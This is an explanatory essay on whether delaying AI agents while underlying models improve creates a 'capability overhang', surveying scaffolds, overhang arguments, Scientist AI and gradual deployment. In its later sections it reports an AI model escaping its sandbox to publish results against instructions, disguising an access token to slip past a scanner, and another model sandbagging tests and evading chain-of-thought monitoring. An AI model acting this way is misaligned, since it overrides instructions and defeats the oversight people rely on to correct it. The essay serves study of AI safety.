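# Capability overhang from delaying AI agency while the underlying models improve

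## What is held back and what is said to build up

A capability overhang is ability that exists in principle but goes unused because something else is missing. In one version of the idea, the missing ingredient is agency, meaning the ability to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using tools and reacting to results. Some researchers would hold agency back while the underlying language models keep improving, because a system that only answers questions can do less damage by itself than one that acts. Critics object that unused ability builds up in the meantime, so whoever adds agency later gets all the accumulated gains at once. The usual alternative is gradual deployment, which means releasing agents whose abilities and permissions increase in small steps as the underlying models improve.

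Either case is hard to judge without knowing what "holding agency back" would leave out. An AI agent has several parts, and different people control them.

### One fault, answered and repaired

Suppose a cinema's booking program prints the previous day's date on tickets for showings at half past midnight, but only in summer. A member of staff can paste the function that formats the dates into a chat window and ask what is wrong. The model answers once. It will probably explain that the program stores times in Coordinated Universal Time, while British clocks run an hour ahead in summer, so half past midnight on Saturday is stored as half past eleven on Friday night. The reply includes two corrected lines. The staff member then has to find the right file, paste the lines in, run the program and check whether anything else has broken.

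The same model can run inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of acting and observing. Engineers also call this a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the two words almost interchangeably but, where a distinction helps, keeps "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product. The scaffold of one small agent in the study is 100 lines of Python. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a user interface, a permission system and plug-ins.

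*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and since each lengthens the prompt, the text may outgrow the context window (the most text a model can take in and produce in a single call). Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

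For the cinema's fault, the loop might go like this. The agent runs the existing tests, which all pass because none covers a showing after midnight. It writes one for a night in July, and the test fails, reproducing the fault. It corrects the date function and runs all the tests again. The ticket test now passes, but a test of the nightly sales report fails because the report uses the same function and relies on the uncorrected date. The agent undoes the change, corrects the date in the ticket code alone, reruns the tests, which all pass, and writes a closing message. Pasting in the chat answer unchanged would have broken the sales report.

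The model is the same whether it gives a single answer or acts as an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes harness design as changing what surrounds a fixed model, without retraining. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the single answer as a limiting case of an agent, with a budget of one model call and no outside action.

### What can vary while knowledge stays fixed

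*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". This is slightly too simple for analyzing delay because it has no separate terms for training or permission.

The underlying model is the trained language model without the software and permissions that let it act. Post-training is any training after the initial training on text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model towards the high-scoring ones. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, starting with the raw model before any post-training. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, although METR spent only a day or two prompting the raw model and thinks more effort would probably have narrowed the gap.

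Post-training alters the underlying model, whereas a scaffold does not. A rule that lets models improve but bars agency would therefore have to separate permitted from forbidden post-training. It is not obvious how, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both a better adviser and a better agent.

Autonomy, or how far a system may act without a person approving each step, is another separate matter. Codex opens each conversation with a message telling the model about its sandbox (a walled-off part of the machine), which folders it may change and when to ask the user first. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. If the user changes the approval setting partway through, the scaffold adds another message and the same model continues the work. Anthropic's *Measuring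 AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", which depends on the model's behaviour, the user's habits of oversight and the product's design.

Why should agency be able to change so much while knowledge and reasoning stay put? Part of the answer lies in how agents fail. In guidelines for people who evaluate models, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures have nothing to do with underlying ability, and a little training or a better scaffold removes them. A model may describe a repair instead of making it, claim that as a language model it has no internet access, wait for a confirmation that will never come, or hand in its work unchecked with most of its budget left. A model that knows all about British summer time can fail the cinema in any of these ways. Real failures have no obvious fix, and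 here METR lists missing expertise, but also forgetting the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the text. That placement matters. Staying on course over many steps is close to the heart of agency, and METR does not count it among the cheap repairs. (METR calls the whole scheme "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", without an experiment to confirm it.)

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat agency as independent of intelligence and give it three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose measuring these from the model's internal activations and adjusting them with "agency sliders". However, their design assumes this independence and they report no experiments, so a slider that lowered persistence might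 also lower competence.

The computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton (2025) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that agency is "a core element of how they can become more intelligent", where "they" are AI systems. An agent acts on an expectation, and when the result differs, it learns something that a passive reader would not. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and that played better as its developers removed human input. If language models are at all similar, a ban on agency that extended to training would also slow the models' improvement, so less unused capability would build up. The example is limited, though, because AlphaZero acted only inside board games. A company could likewise train a model as an agent in closed practice environments and then sell it only as a chatbot.

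Engineers have also found that the effects of models and scaffolds do not simply add up. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a training method whose gains for the same model ranged from under one percentage point to more than twenty, depending on the harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses models trained from scratch on nested parentheses and the puzzle game Sokoban to make a more theoretical point, that a model may be able to carry out each step of a scaffold's procedure and still be unable to represent the procedure as a whole. So it is somewhat misleading to say that an agent's ability was "in" the model all along. This probably matters less for the worry about overhang than it seems to, because that worry depends on whether somebody can put the model and scaffold together quickly.

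### Three ways of holding agency back

A developer can decline to build agents. It trains its models on text and on answering questions, but writes no scaffold and does no reinforcement learning on tasks like fixing software. Boddy and Joseph draw on a similar proposal, Scientist AI, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, for a system that explains the world from observations but takes no action in it, though Boddy and Joseph would allow agency up to a legal ceiling. If the developer builds no agents, the cinema gets only advice, and not even the developer knows how well the model would do as an agent.

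Ending such a halt takes engineering, and how much it takes is the main unknown in catch-up time. Catch-up time is how long it takes, after the restraint ends, to close the gap between existing agents and those the current models could support. A halt by developers also leaves other people free to build agents. Anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold for it, and METR tells evaluators to allow for users who try many approaches and for outsiders who retrain a stolen model.

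A developer can also build the agent and keep it in-house. Its staff use the agent to fix faults while the cinema still has only a chat window. The developer knows what the agent can do, so the gap is between the developer and everyone else. Release could technically close that gap in a day, but the cinema and whoever protects its website from break-ins would have had no practice with such a system.

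The mildest restraint is to release an agent with little autonomy. Anthropic ships Claude Code with settings that require the user to approve each action, so the user sees every command and edit before it takes effect. The agent's ability to act without approval goes unused, but any user can allow more of it by changing a setting. The warning that unused capability will build up and then be released in a sudden jump fits this case less well than an outright halt, because users learn along the way what the agent attempts and where it goes wrong.

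### From hardware overhang to agency overhang

The word "overhang" comes from an older worry about computers. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence remain very hard to develop. By the time the software exists, cheap machines can run enormous numbers of copies. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the standard definition, a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. In the alternative AI Impacts describes, the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and the first powerful AI stays rare for a while.

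The term's meaning has since shifted. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post on the same forum, says researchers use the term in several senses and advises them to define it or drop it.

Some people who feared advanced AI used the hardware version of the overhang argument to call for building it as fast as possible, so that the leading systems would always need most of the world's computing power and no idle reserve could form. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superhuman AI, recounts this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* and calls racing suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe.

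An agency overhang is the gap between what a current model could do as a well-built agent and what existing agents do. *The Agency Overhang* (Ladish, 2023), written in the spring when GPT-4 came out, adapts the idea of an overhang to AI agency. Ladish thought that models' quick cognitive ability was going unused because they lacked planning and execution skills. He thought these skills could arrive suddenly during training, or over weeks or months through better scaffolds. He proposed stopping the training of stronger models and warned against rushing to build agents.

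Capability overhang is easy to confuse with two related terms. An elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best performance anyone could get from it. METR cites this gap as a reason to include a safety margin when interpreting test results. Anthropic uses "deployment overhang" to mean the gap between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy its users grant it.

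Suppose a hundred cinemas have a hundred ticketing faults between them, and one model is used to repair them (the figures are invented). A safety tester using the model with a crude scaffold gets 30 repairs. The best agent on sale, built on the same model, manages 50, and a better scaffold and some further training would bring that to 70. The agency overhang is then 20 repairs, from 50 to 70. The tester's elicitation gap is 40, from 30 to 70. This gap reflects what the tester doesn't know about the model, so it would remain even if the 70-repair agent were already on sale. Suppose also that the cinemas let the agent on sale finish only 10 repairs without approving its steps, though it would do just as well on all 50 unattended. The deployment overhang is the other 40 repairs, and closing it requires no new technology.

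Counting repairs works only when the tasks are similar. A common measure for tasks of different sizes is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Agents improve whenever a stronger model comes out, even without a delay, so a fast rise in their capabilities after a delay proves little by itself. The question is whether delaying agency while models improve makes the later rise steeper and more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. It could be steeper only if models keep improving during the delay, those gains carry over to agents, and agents catch up quickly once the delay ends. Whether it is also more dangerous depends on who adds the agency and how well prepared everyone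 else is when they do.

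## The argument that delay stores up a jump

The case against holding agency back has five premises, and any of them could fail without the others.

1. The underlying models keep improving during the delay. If they stop too, the agency overhang stays the size it was at the start.
2. The improvement carries over to agents. If it consists of, say, a better memory for case law, the delay produces a better legal reference book and no jump.
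3. Developers can add agency quickly once they try. If the work takes years, agents improve gradually after the delay too, and the delay has bought real time.
4. Someone will add it. Otherwise the unused capability stays unused.
5. A fast rise is worse than a slow rise to the same level. If it isn't, the jump may still happen, but it gives nobody a reason to release agents earlier.

Most of the argument's premises are matters of degree. If agents caught up with the underlying models in a month, there would be almost no time to react, while three years might be enough. People usually defend the claim that a fast catch-up is worse than a slow one by pointing out that weak agents give warning of strong ones. Someone who favours delay can accept that and still object that the two cases may differ in more than speed, because if safety research makes progress during the delay, agents of a given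 ability may be less dangerous when they arrive.

### Two posts, one diagnosis

*The Agency Overhang* already contains most of the argument. Ladish used "agency" to mean the ability to do ambitious things, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. GPT-4 could do neither, and he did not claim to know whether training or scaffolds would change that. The method hardly mattered to his argument, because he saw the danger in agency catching up with a model's other capabilities, by whatever route. He also expected people to underestimate how fast that could happen.

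Ladish had a practical reason to think that better models would make better agents. The scaffolds of 2023, such as AutoGPT, which had GPT-4 write its own next prompts, could work with any model. A hobbyist could take a scaffold built for one model and put a stronger one inside it. It follows that safety tests of a bare model are not enough, and he imagined a GPT-5 that posed no large risk alone but showed dangerous abilities inside a powerful scaffold. He raised the further possibility that a model good at programming could write better scaffolds for itself, which would take far less computing power than training a new model. (He didn't expect this to work well with the models of the time.)

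He wanted a pause in training and no rush to build agents, but he also wanted researchers to study agents built from weak models. They would start with GPT-3 and move up to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only after showing that they understood how such agents form goals. They would work under tight security and not publish results about what the agents could do. A commenter under the post added that it was a reason to be worried already, not an argument for making models agentic "in the wild".

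Larks (2024), in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, explains how tools that never act can still make agents more dangerous. A weak agent stops being weak when it can consult a strong planning tool. People used to expect the first goal-seeking AI systems to have perhaps about as much influence as an ordinary person who plans badly, which would have given the world some time to get used to them.

Suppose somebody tells a small, cheap agent to break into a cinema's ticketing system. The agent can run commands and remember its goal, but it plans badly, so it tries one list of passwords until the site locks it out. With access to a strong chat model, it could describe the login page, ask what a security tester would check next, follow the advice and report back. If the chat model doesn't refuse, the agent gets most of the planning it lacked from a model that only answers questions.

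Larks argues that some safety research, by making language models more reliable, may raise their planning from slightly below human level to slightly above it. People gain little from the improvement up to human level, since they can already plan that well, but a future agent gains a great deal because it would otherwise have no planner that good to consult. Larks probably understates what people gain, as cheap planning is useful even to those who can plan. Still, the argument is a reason to doubt that improving a tool is harmless just because the tool takes no action.

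Larks doubts that the obvious response, restricting agents and promoting tools, would last, because machine-learning researchers "love making things". Larks therefore raises the possibility of doing the opposite, speeding up research on agents as much as possible while slowing down the planning tools. Influential agents would then arrive before the tools they could use became too powerful.

### Why the remedies differ

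One can limit an agency overhang by slowing the models or by developing agents sooner. Ladish and Larks would both slow the models, but they disagree about agents because they differ on what is inevitable. If capable agents will come whatever anyone does, it is better that they come while the tools they can consult are weak. If people can still prevent or postpone them, developing them sooner brings the danger closer for no good reason.

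They also differ on timing. Larks hopes for a stage in which agents are too weak to do much harm. By 2023 Ladish already considered it dangerous to make a model as strong as GPT-4 more agentic, so in his view that stage had largely passed for frontier models. He would have recreated it in the laboratory with older models.

AI companies follow neither remedy when they release agents while training stronger models. A company that cites the overhang as its reason for releasing agents has adopted only half of Larks's suggestion. The gap shrinks only if agents improve faster than the underlying models' capacity to support them, which releasing an agent each year doesn't guarantee.

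Larks's suggestion has a further drawback. Suppose models could support agents at level 10, on some invented scale, while existing agents are at level 4. Raising the agents to level 9 cuts the overhang from 6 to 1, but it also puts level 9 agents into the world immediately. This is an improvement only if a future jump of six levels would be worse than having much stronger agents now, and we can't determine that from the size of the overhang.

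### How long adding agency would take

The premise that agency can come quickly is the most technical of the five. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He used "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has, and he treated the step from chatbot to agent as the main unhobbling still to come.

He also tried to estimate the size of the overhang. He thought GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of coherent reasoning on a problem, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute would use 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week and about a million in a month. A model that stayed coherent for millions of tokens would be like a person who could spend months on a problem, and would use roughly 10,000 times as many tokens as GPT-4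 could.

Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex to estimate how much training a given amount of thinking time is worth. In Hex, giving a program about 16 times as much computing power while it plays improves it about as much as giving it 10 times as much during training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times as much thinking would be worth very roughly 1,000 times as much training, an overhang he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. However, Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, which a month of office work usually lacks, and Aschenbrenner presented the comparison only as a hypothetical.

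Aschenbrenner thought "a small amount of" reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and to notice its own errors. But the best argument against his optimism is in his own footnote to that passage. Hardly anyone publishes a complete record of their thoughts during a month-long project, so internet text contains few examples of planning and self-correction over that length of time. He wrote that the ability "will require a new kind of training".

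If agents need records of long tasks, including false starts and corrections, somebody has to produce those records, most likely by running agents. A developer that has never run one would have to start collecting them when the delay ended. The delay would then have held back agents' abilities, which would rise more slowly afterwards than the strength of the models would suggest. This reply is strongest when the delay covers training as well as release, and much weaker if the developer has trained agents in-house and only declined to sell them, because the records accumulate anyway.

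The first attempts to build agents from GPT-4 didn't settle the question. Ladish had allowed for a transition lasting weeks or months, yet about a year after his post Aschenbrenner was still describing models that went "off the rails" or got stuck on long work. The scaffolds may have been too crude, or GPT-4 may have had less unused planning ability than Ladish supposed. If GPT-4 had less, the overhang of 2023 was small and the progress since then has come largely from better models. Poor results from a scaffold are compatible with both explanations, which makes an overhang hard to estimate before an agent exists.

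### An abrupt effect without a delay

Aschenbrenner argued that a jump could happen even if nobody holds agency back. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work before they can use a half-capable agent, such as connecting it to their systems, changing how their staff work and arranging for someone to check the results. A fully capable agent, which he called a "drop-in remote worker", would need much less of this because it could learn the job as a new employee does. If the tedious work takes longer than improving the agents, the better agent arrives before companies have made full use of the weaker one.

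Suppose the cinema chain starts an eighteen-month project to fit a half-capable agent into its booking system. After twelve months, a much better agent comes out that needs only an account and a few messages from the manager. The chain abandons the project and goes from almost no automation to a great deal in something close to a single jump, even though the agents themselves improved in steps.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous". He claimed only that companies would not have "fully harnessed" the weaker agents, not that they would skip them altogether. In the PDF he wrote that the importance of unhobbling "might lead to" this effect, but in the web version of the chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that he expects it to. He also allowed that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots", in which case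 there would be no jump.

His claim is about money and jobs, so it does not show that agents' abilities will jump. Programmers also have not skipped the intermediate stage, since they use agents such as Claude Code and Codex that still need supervision. But software may be an unusually easy case, because the work is already text on a computer and an agent can often run tests to check whether it has succeeded. A hospital or a cinema chain has more to rearrange before it can hand work over to agents.

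If Aschenbrenner's reasoning is right, releasing agents in small steps will not by itself produce a smooth economic effect, because companies may be unable to keep up with the steps. Slowing the steps would help them. The cinema chain, for example, could finish its eighteen-month project if the better agent took three years to arrive. A complete halt would not help in the same way, because companies would have no half-capable agent to integrate. So an argument against halting agents does not necessarily apply to slowing them.

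### The imagined reckless developer

People who argue that someone will add agency often have in mind a careless developer who appears late in the delay and uses everything the careful ones held back. Critics object that this developer is imaginary and that companies invoke the threat to excuse their own haste. The companies may also be making the threat worse, because in racing ahead they publish methods, train engineers and give chipmakers a reason to build better hardware, all of which a careless latecomer can use.

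The argument can hold even if no company is reckless. If one careful company stops building agents, another that is nearly as careful can continue. If the overhang is large, the second company's agents will improve quickly, and it will have less time to test each one before the next is ready. Its caution will therefore accomplish less.

That reasoning applies to a voluntary halt by one company. A law that bound every developer would be different, because no rival could lawfully carry on. Societies do sometimes leave a possible technology alone. Scientists cloned a sheep in the 1990s, and nobody has yet produced a confirmed human clone. But a ban on agents would be much harder to enforce than a ban on human cloning, because cloning a person takes a laboratory, while a usable agent scaffold can be 100 lines of code. The people it restrained would also have much more to gain by breaking it,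 since companies already sell agents and human cloning has little commercial value.

Some users are reckless. Ladish reports that within a day of AutoGPT's release, somebody had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible. A 2023 agent could do little with that order, but a stronger model in the same scaffold might do more. Whether this person could get such a model depends on how its developer distributes it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a user or cut off access, but it can do neither once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ladish wanted companies to stop outsiders from retraining models to work better as agents, which they can do only if they haven't published the weights.

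### Scientist AI and the people who might turn it into an agent

The most developed proposal for capable AI without agency is Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI system is dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, goals and a range of actions it can take. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to giving the probability that a statement is true.

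The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine then estimates how probable a possible answer to a question is by averaging over the theories. It keeps no memory of earlier questions. The aim is a system that can predict what a thief would do without having a goal of stealing.

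Bengio and colleagues propose to protect people from dangerous agents with Scientist AI, a system that doesn't itself act. It would serve as a guardrail that every action of an agent must pass before taking effect. Suppose the cinema's repair agent wants to email everyone whose ticket had the wrong date, and the cinema has told it not to misuse customers' data. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the email breaks at least one plausible meaning of that rule, and blocks the email if the probability is above a set limit.

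A non-agentic model works as a guardrail only if it is at least as intelligent as the agent it checks, and the 2025 paper makes that a requirement. The model therefore has to keep improving for as long as agents do. This means the proposal deliberately includes the first premise of the overhang argument, that the underlying models keep improving. A predictor good enough to catch a clever agent's plans would also be good at helping to make them.

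Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and act on the answers, in the same kind of loop that turns a chatbot into an agent. The researchers don't estimate how long such an agent would take to build or how well it would perform. A system that only assigns probabilities might make a slow and expensive agent, because something has to propose the actions for it to assess, but nothing in the design prevents this use.

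The Scientist AI proposal relies partly on technical measures to prevent misuse. A second copy of Scientist AI could judge whether a question or its answer is too dangerous, and security around the system could limit who uses it. But the proposal says that these measures are not enough alone, and that laws and international treaties are also necessary. It accepts that competition is pushing companies and countries towards agents, and presents global coordination as the only way out. The hope is that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can have most of the benefits of AI without agents. This addresses the premise that someone will add agency by trying to weaken the motive to do so. How much it weakens that motive depends on how much more an agent is worth than a very good adviser, and present investment suggests that companies think it is worth a lot.

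The newest version of the proposal is more precise about what it covers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards particular outcomes in the world. Any agency the system needs comes from a separate scaffold, whose code people can inspect, and a guardrail decides whether to release each answer. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system answers, p₁, with the probability if it stays silent, p₀, and withholds the answer when

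log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit that people set. If harm has a 1% chance without the answer and a 2% chance with it, the left side is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). A limit of 0.5 would block the answer and a limit of 1 would let it through. Harm that would happen anyway does not count against answering.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in the training steers towards them. However, they list only requirements, not a finished method, for one important stage, which is sorting the training text into facts and mere claims.

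Even a complete proof would leave the overhang argument largely unaffected. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, concerns systems that become goal-directed without their designers intending it, whereas the overhang argument concerns people who build agents deliberately. The 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse from its guarantees, and Bengio and colleagues note that these "do not preclude" using the predictor as part of an agent. The guardrail restrains only agents whose operators install it, so someone who copied the predictor and wrapped it in a scaffold could leave the guardrail out.

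Much therefore depends on who has access to the predictor. If a few careful organisations keep it on their own servers, they hold both the unused capability and the means of checking agents, and a careless developer has to build a comparable model before turning it into an agent. If the weights leak, that developer can start from the same model. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that treaties can reduce the risk of a hostile group turning a non-agentic system into a dangerous agent but cannot remove it, and that defending against such an agent might take a safe superintelligent agent.

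They would use Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely, and if so how. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also says his final aim is to design safe agents. He therefore intends the delay to be temporary, and hopes it will produce a predictor that people can trust before they build powerful agents. Critics of delay doubt that everyone else will wait that long.

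## The reply that gradual deployment gives warning and time to adapt

Another objection to waiting is that people learn little about agents they have never used. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made this case for AI in general. The company aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It planned to release weaker systems along the way, an approach it calls iterative deployment, to avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario. While the stakes were fairly low, people could find out what the systems did well and badly, the economy could adjust and governments could write rules.

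OpenAI makes money by releasing AI systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it did say that it would change course if the harms of release, such as help for malicious users or an unsafe race between developers, came to outweigh the benefits. Weighing these harms and benefits for agents requires considering how early agents would make later ones safer, which they could do in at least four ways.

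### Four ways early agents could help

Gradual deployment can expose agents' failures while the agents are too weak to do much damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. In an internal test based on a public contest, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but the model instead followed the contest's rules, which called for posting on GitHub, a public website for code. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published its training method. Other contestants used the method in their own entries, but the incident did little other damage. OpenAI learned from it that the sandbox had a hole and that this model would look for one.

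Developers and users can also learn to supervise agents. In another task, the same model tried to get at other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it because its command contained an access token (a string that works like a password). The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the command ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and many safety controls judge one action at a time. OpenAI paused internal use and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. In OpenAI's own replay of some earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. Users can learn from the failures they see. A cinema manager who has seen an agent break the sales report while correcting ticket dates will check it next time.

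Institutions respond to capabilities they can see. A court or legislature can do little with a forecast that agents may one day break into other companies' systems. But after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California sued OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

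Finally, early work on agents lets them reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models. Suppose two agents can each repair 60 of the hundred ticketing faults. One combines a modest model with a scaffold that makes it write a test, check its work and try again. The other puts a much stronger model in a crude scaffold. The modest model probably knows less about deceiving a tester and does more of its work in steps that people can read. If developers neglect scaffolds for years, the first useful agents will contain the stronger kind of model. The benefit of starting early doesn't depend on anybody learning anything, but it is temporary, because a developer can later put the stronger model in the better scaffold.

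### Christiano and Habryka on readable agents

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center started the evaluation team that became METR, argued in 2023 that agents built from language models were a comparatively safe route to powerful AI. He was defending the decision to publish what such agents could and could not do, even if publishing sped up work on them.

Christiano had in mind agents like AutoGPT, which split a goal into tasks that people understand and pass the results along in ordinary language. At each step, the model does roughly what it predicts a person would do or approve of. A plan to rob a bank would have to appear as a written step, and the model would probably refuse it. Christiano was more afraid of training a large model on outcomes until it succeeds, without anyone knowing how it does so. A model trained that way might learn to behave well only to get through training,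 and he thought this was less likely if much of the agent's ability came from parts that people had designed. He even thought agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

He also thought that governments react mainly to what AI systems can demonstrably do, and that developers who underestimate their models will protect them too weakly. He shared the worry about an agency overhang and tried to estimate how many days early work on agents would save later, but he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents.

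Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, replied in the comments that developers were unlikely to go on building agents this way. He said that AutoGPT did not really work, and that he knew of hardly any task on which splitting up the problem beat a good prompt. He expected developers to use end-to-end reinforcement learning instead, training a model on whole complicated tasks and rewarding it for the outcome. The planning would then happen inside the model, where it is hard to inspect. He considered this one of the worst ways to build agents, and predicted that models' written reasoning would become a less faithful record of how they reach their answers. He agreed that publishing information about capabilities was probably good, so the two mostly disagreed about what future agents would be like.

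Christiano expected end-to-end training to add little. He thought that even models trained that way would reason in steps that at least looked human and use the same tools as people. He did not reject reinforcement learning altogether, but preferred to reward each action according to an overseer's judgement of it, regardless of its eventual outcome.

### What has happened to readable reasoning

Habryka was right about the importance of reinforcement learning, which is now so central that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The model that went after other systems' solutions also did something close to the reward hacking that Christiano had hoped would come late. But his hope was about agents assembled from readable steps, and developers have mostly built agents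 differently.

Christiano was right that models would keep reasoning in words. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. The model that split the access token wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so to get around the scanner. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommends reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

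By September 2026, the warning that developers could get from monitoring a model's reasoning was shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly released, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Across OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It therefore seems to behave better while being harder to monitor, which would make it harder to notice if its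 behavior got worse.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models harder to monitor through their chains of thought. One cause is a better underlying model. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can solve more without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning can add to the problem by giving a model more control over what it writes. The researchers measured only these two abilities, which they call imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but they conclude that this kind of monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

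This matters for delay because the underlying model gets harder to read even if nobody makes it into an agent. After a few years of delay, the first agents would contain models that need to write down less of their reasoning, which supports Christiano's preference for weaker models. But training an early agent with reinforcement learning may also make its reasoning somewhat harder to read. The results are a better argument for keeping the models inside agents weak than for building agents early.

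Developers may be able to train some readability back in. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less readable, for instance because training had compressed it or taught the model to get past a monitor. Whether the method would work on a model like Astra is an open question.

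### What release costs

Successful products attract investment that pays for stronger models, which shortens the time gradual deployment is supposed to give people to adapt. Christiano answered a version of this objection in 2023. He thought the people most eager to build bigger models were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little speed, while clearer evidence could change policy substantially. He guessed, without claiming precision, that publishing information about capabilities did five to ten times as much good as harm. But he was defending the publication of test results, and a product also brings in revenue that the company can spend on the next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now sounds somewhat alarmed by the industry's pace. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he said it would be "very bad" if AI companies and the world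 treated the next four years like the last four.

People may also get used to small failures. If an agent makes forty harmless mistakes, the report of the forty-first will get less attention, even if it describes something worse. Companies can also treat a harmless outcome as proof that a precaution was unnecessary. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. Altman (2026) calls this a "misplaced worry" in *Our principles*, but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes a similar account by the company. He argues that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts welcomed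 the caution given what people knew at the time.

Brundage has the stronger argument. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, and a company that regrets every unnecessary precaution will take fewer as its models get stronger. But OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after failures that had done little damage, so small failures don't always lead to complacency.

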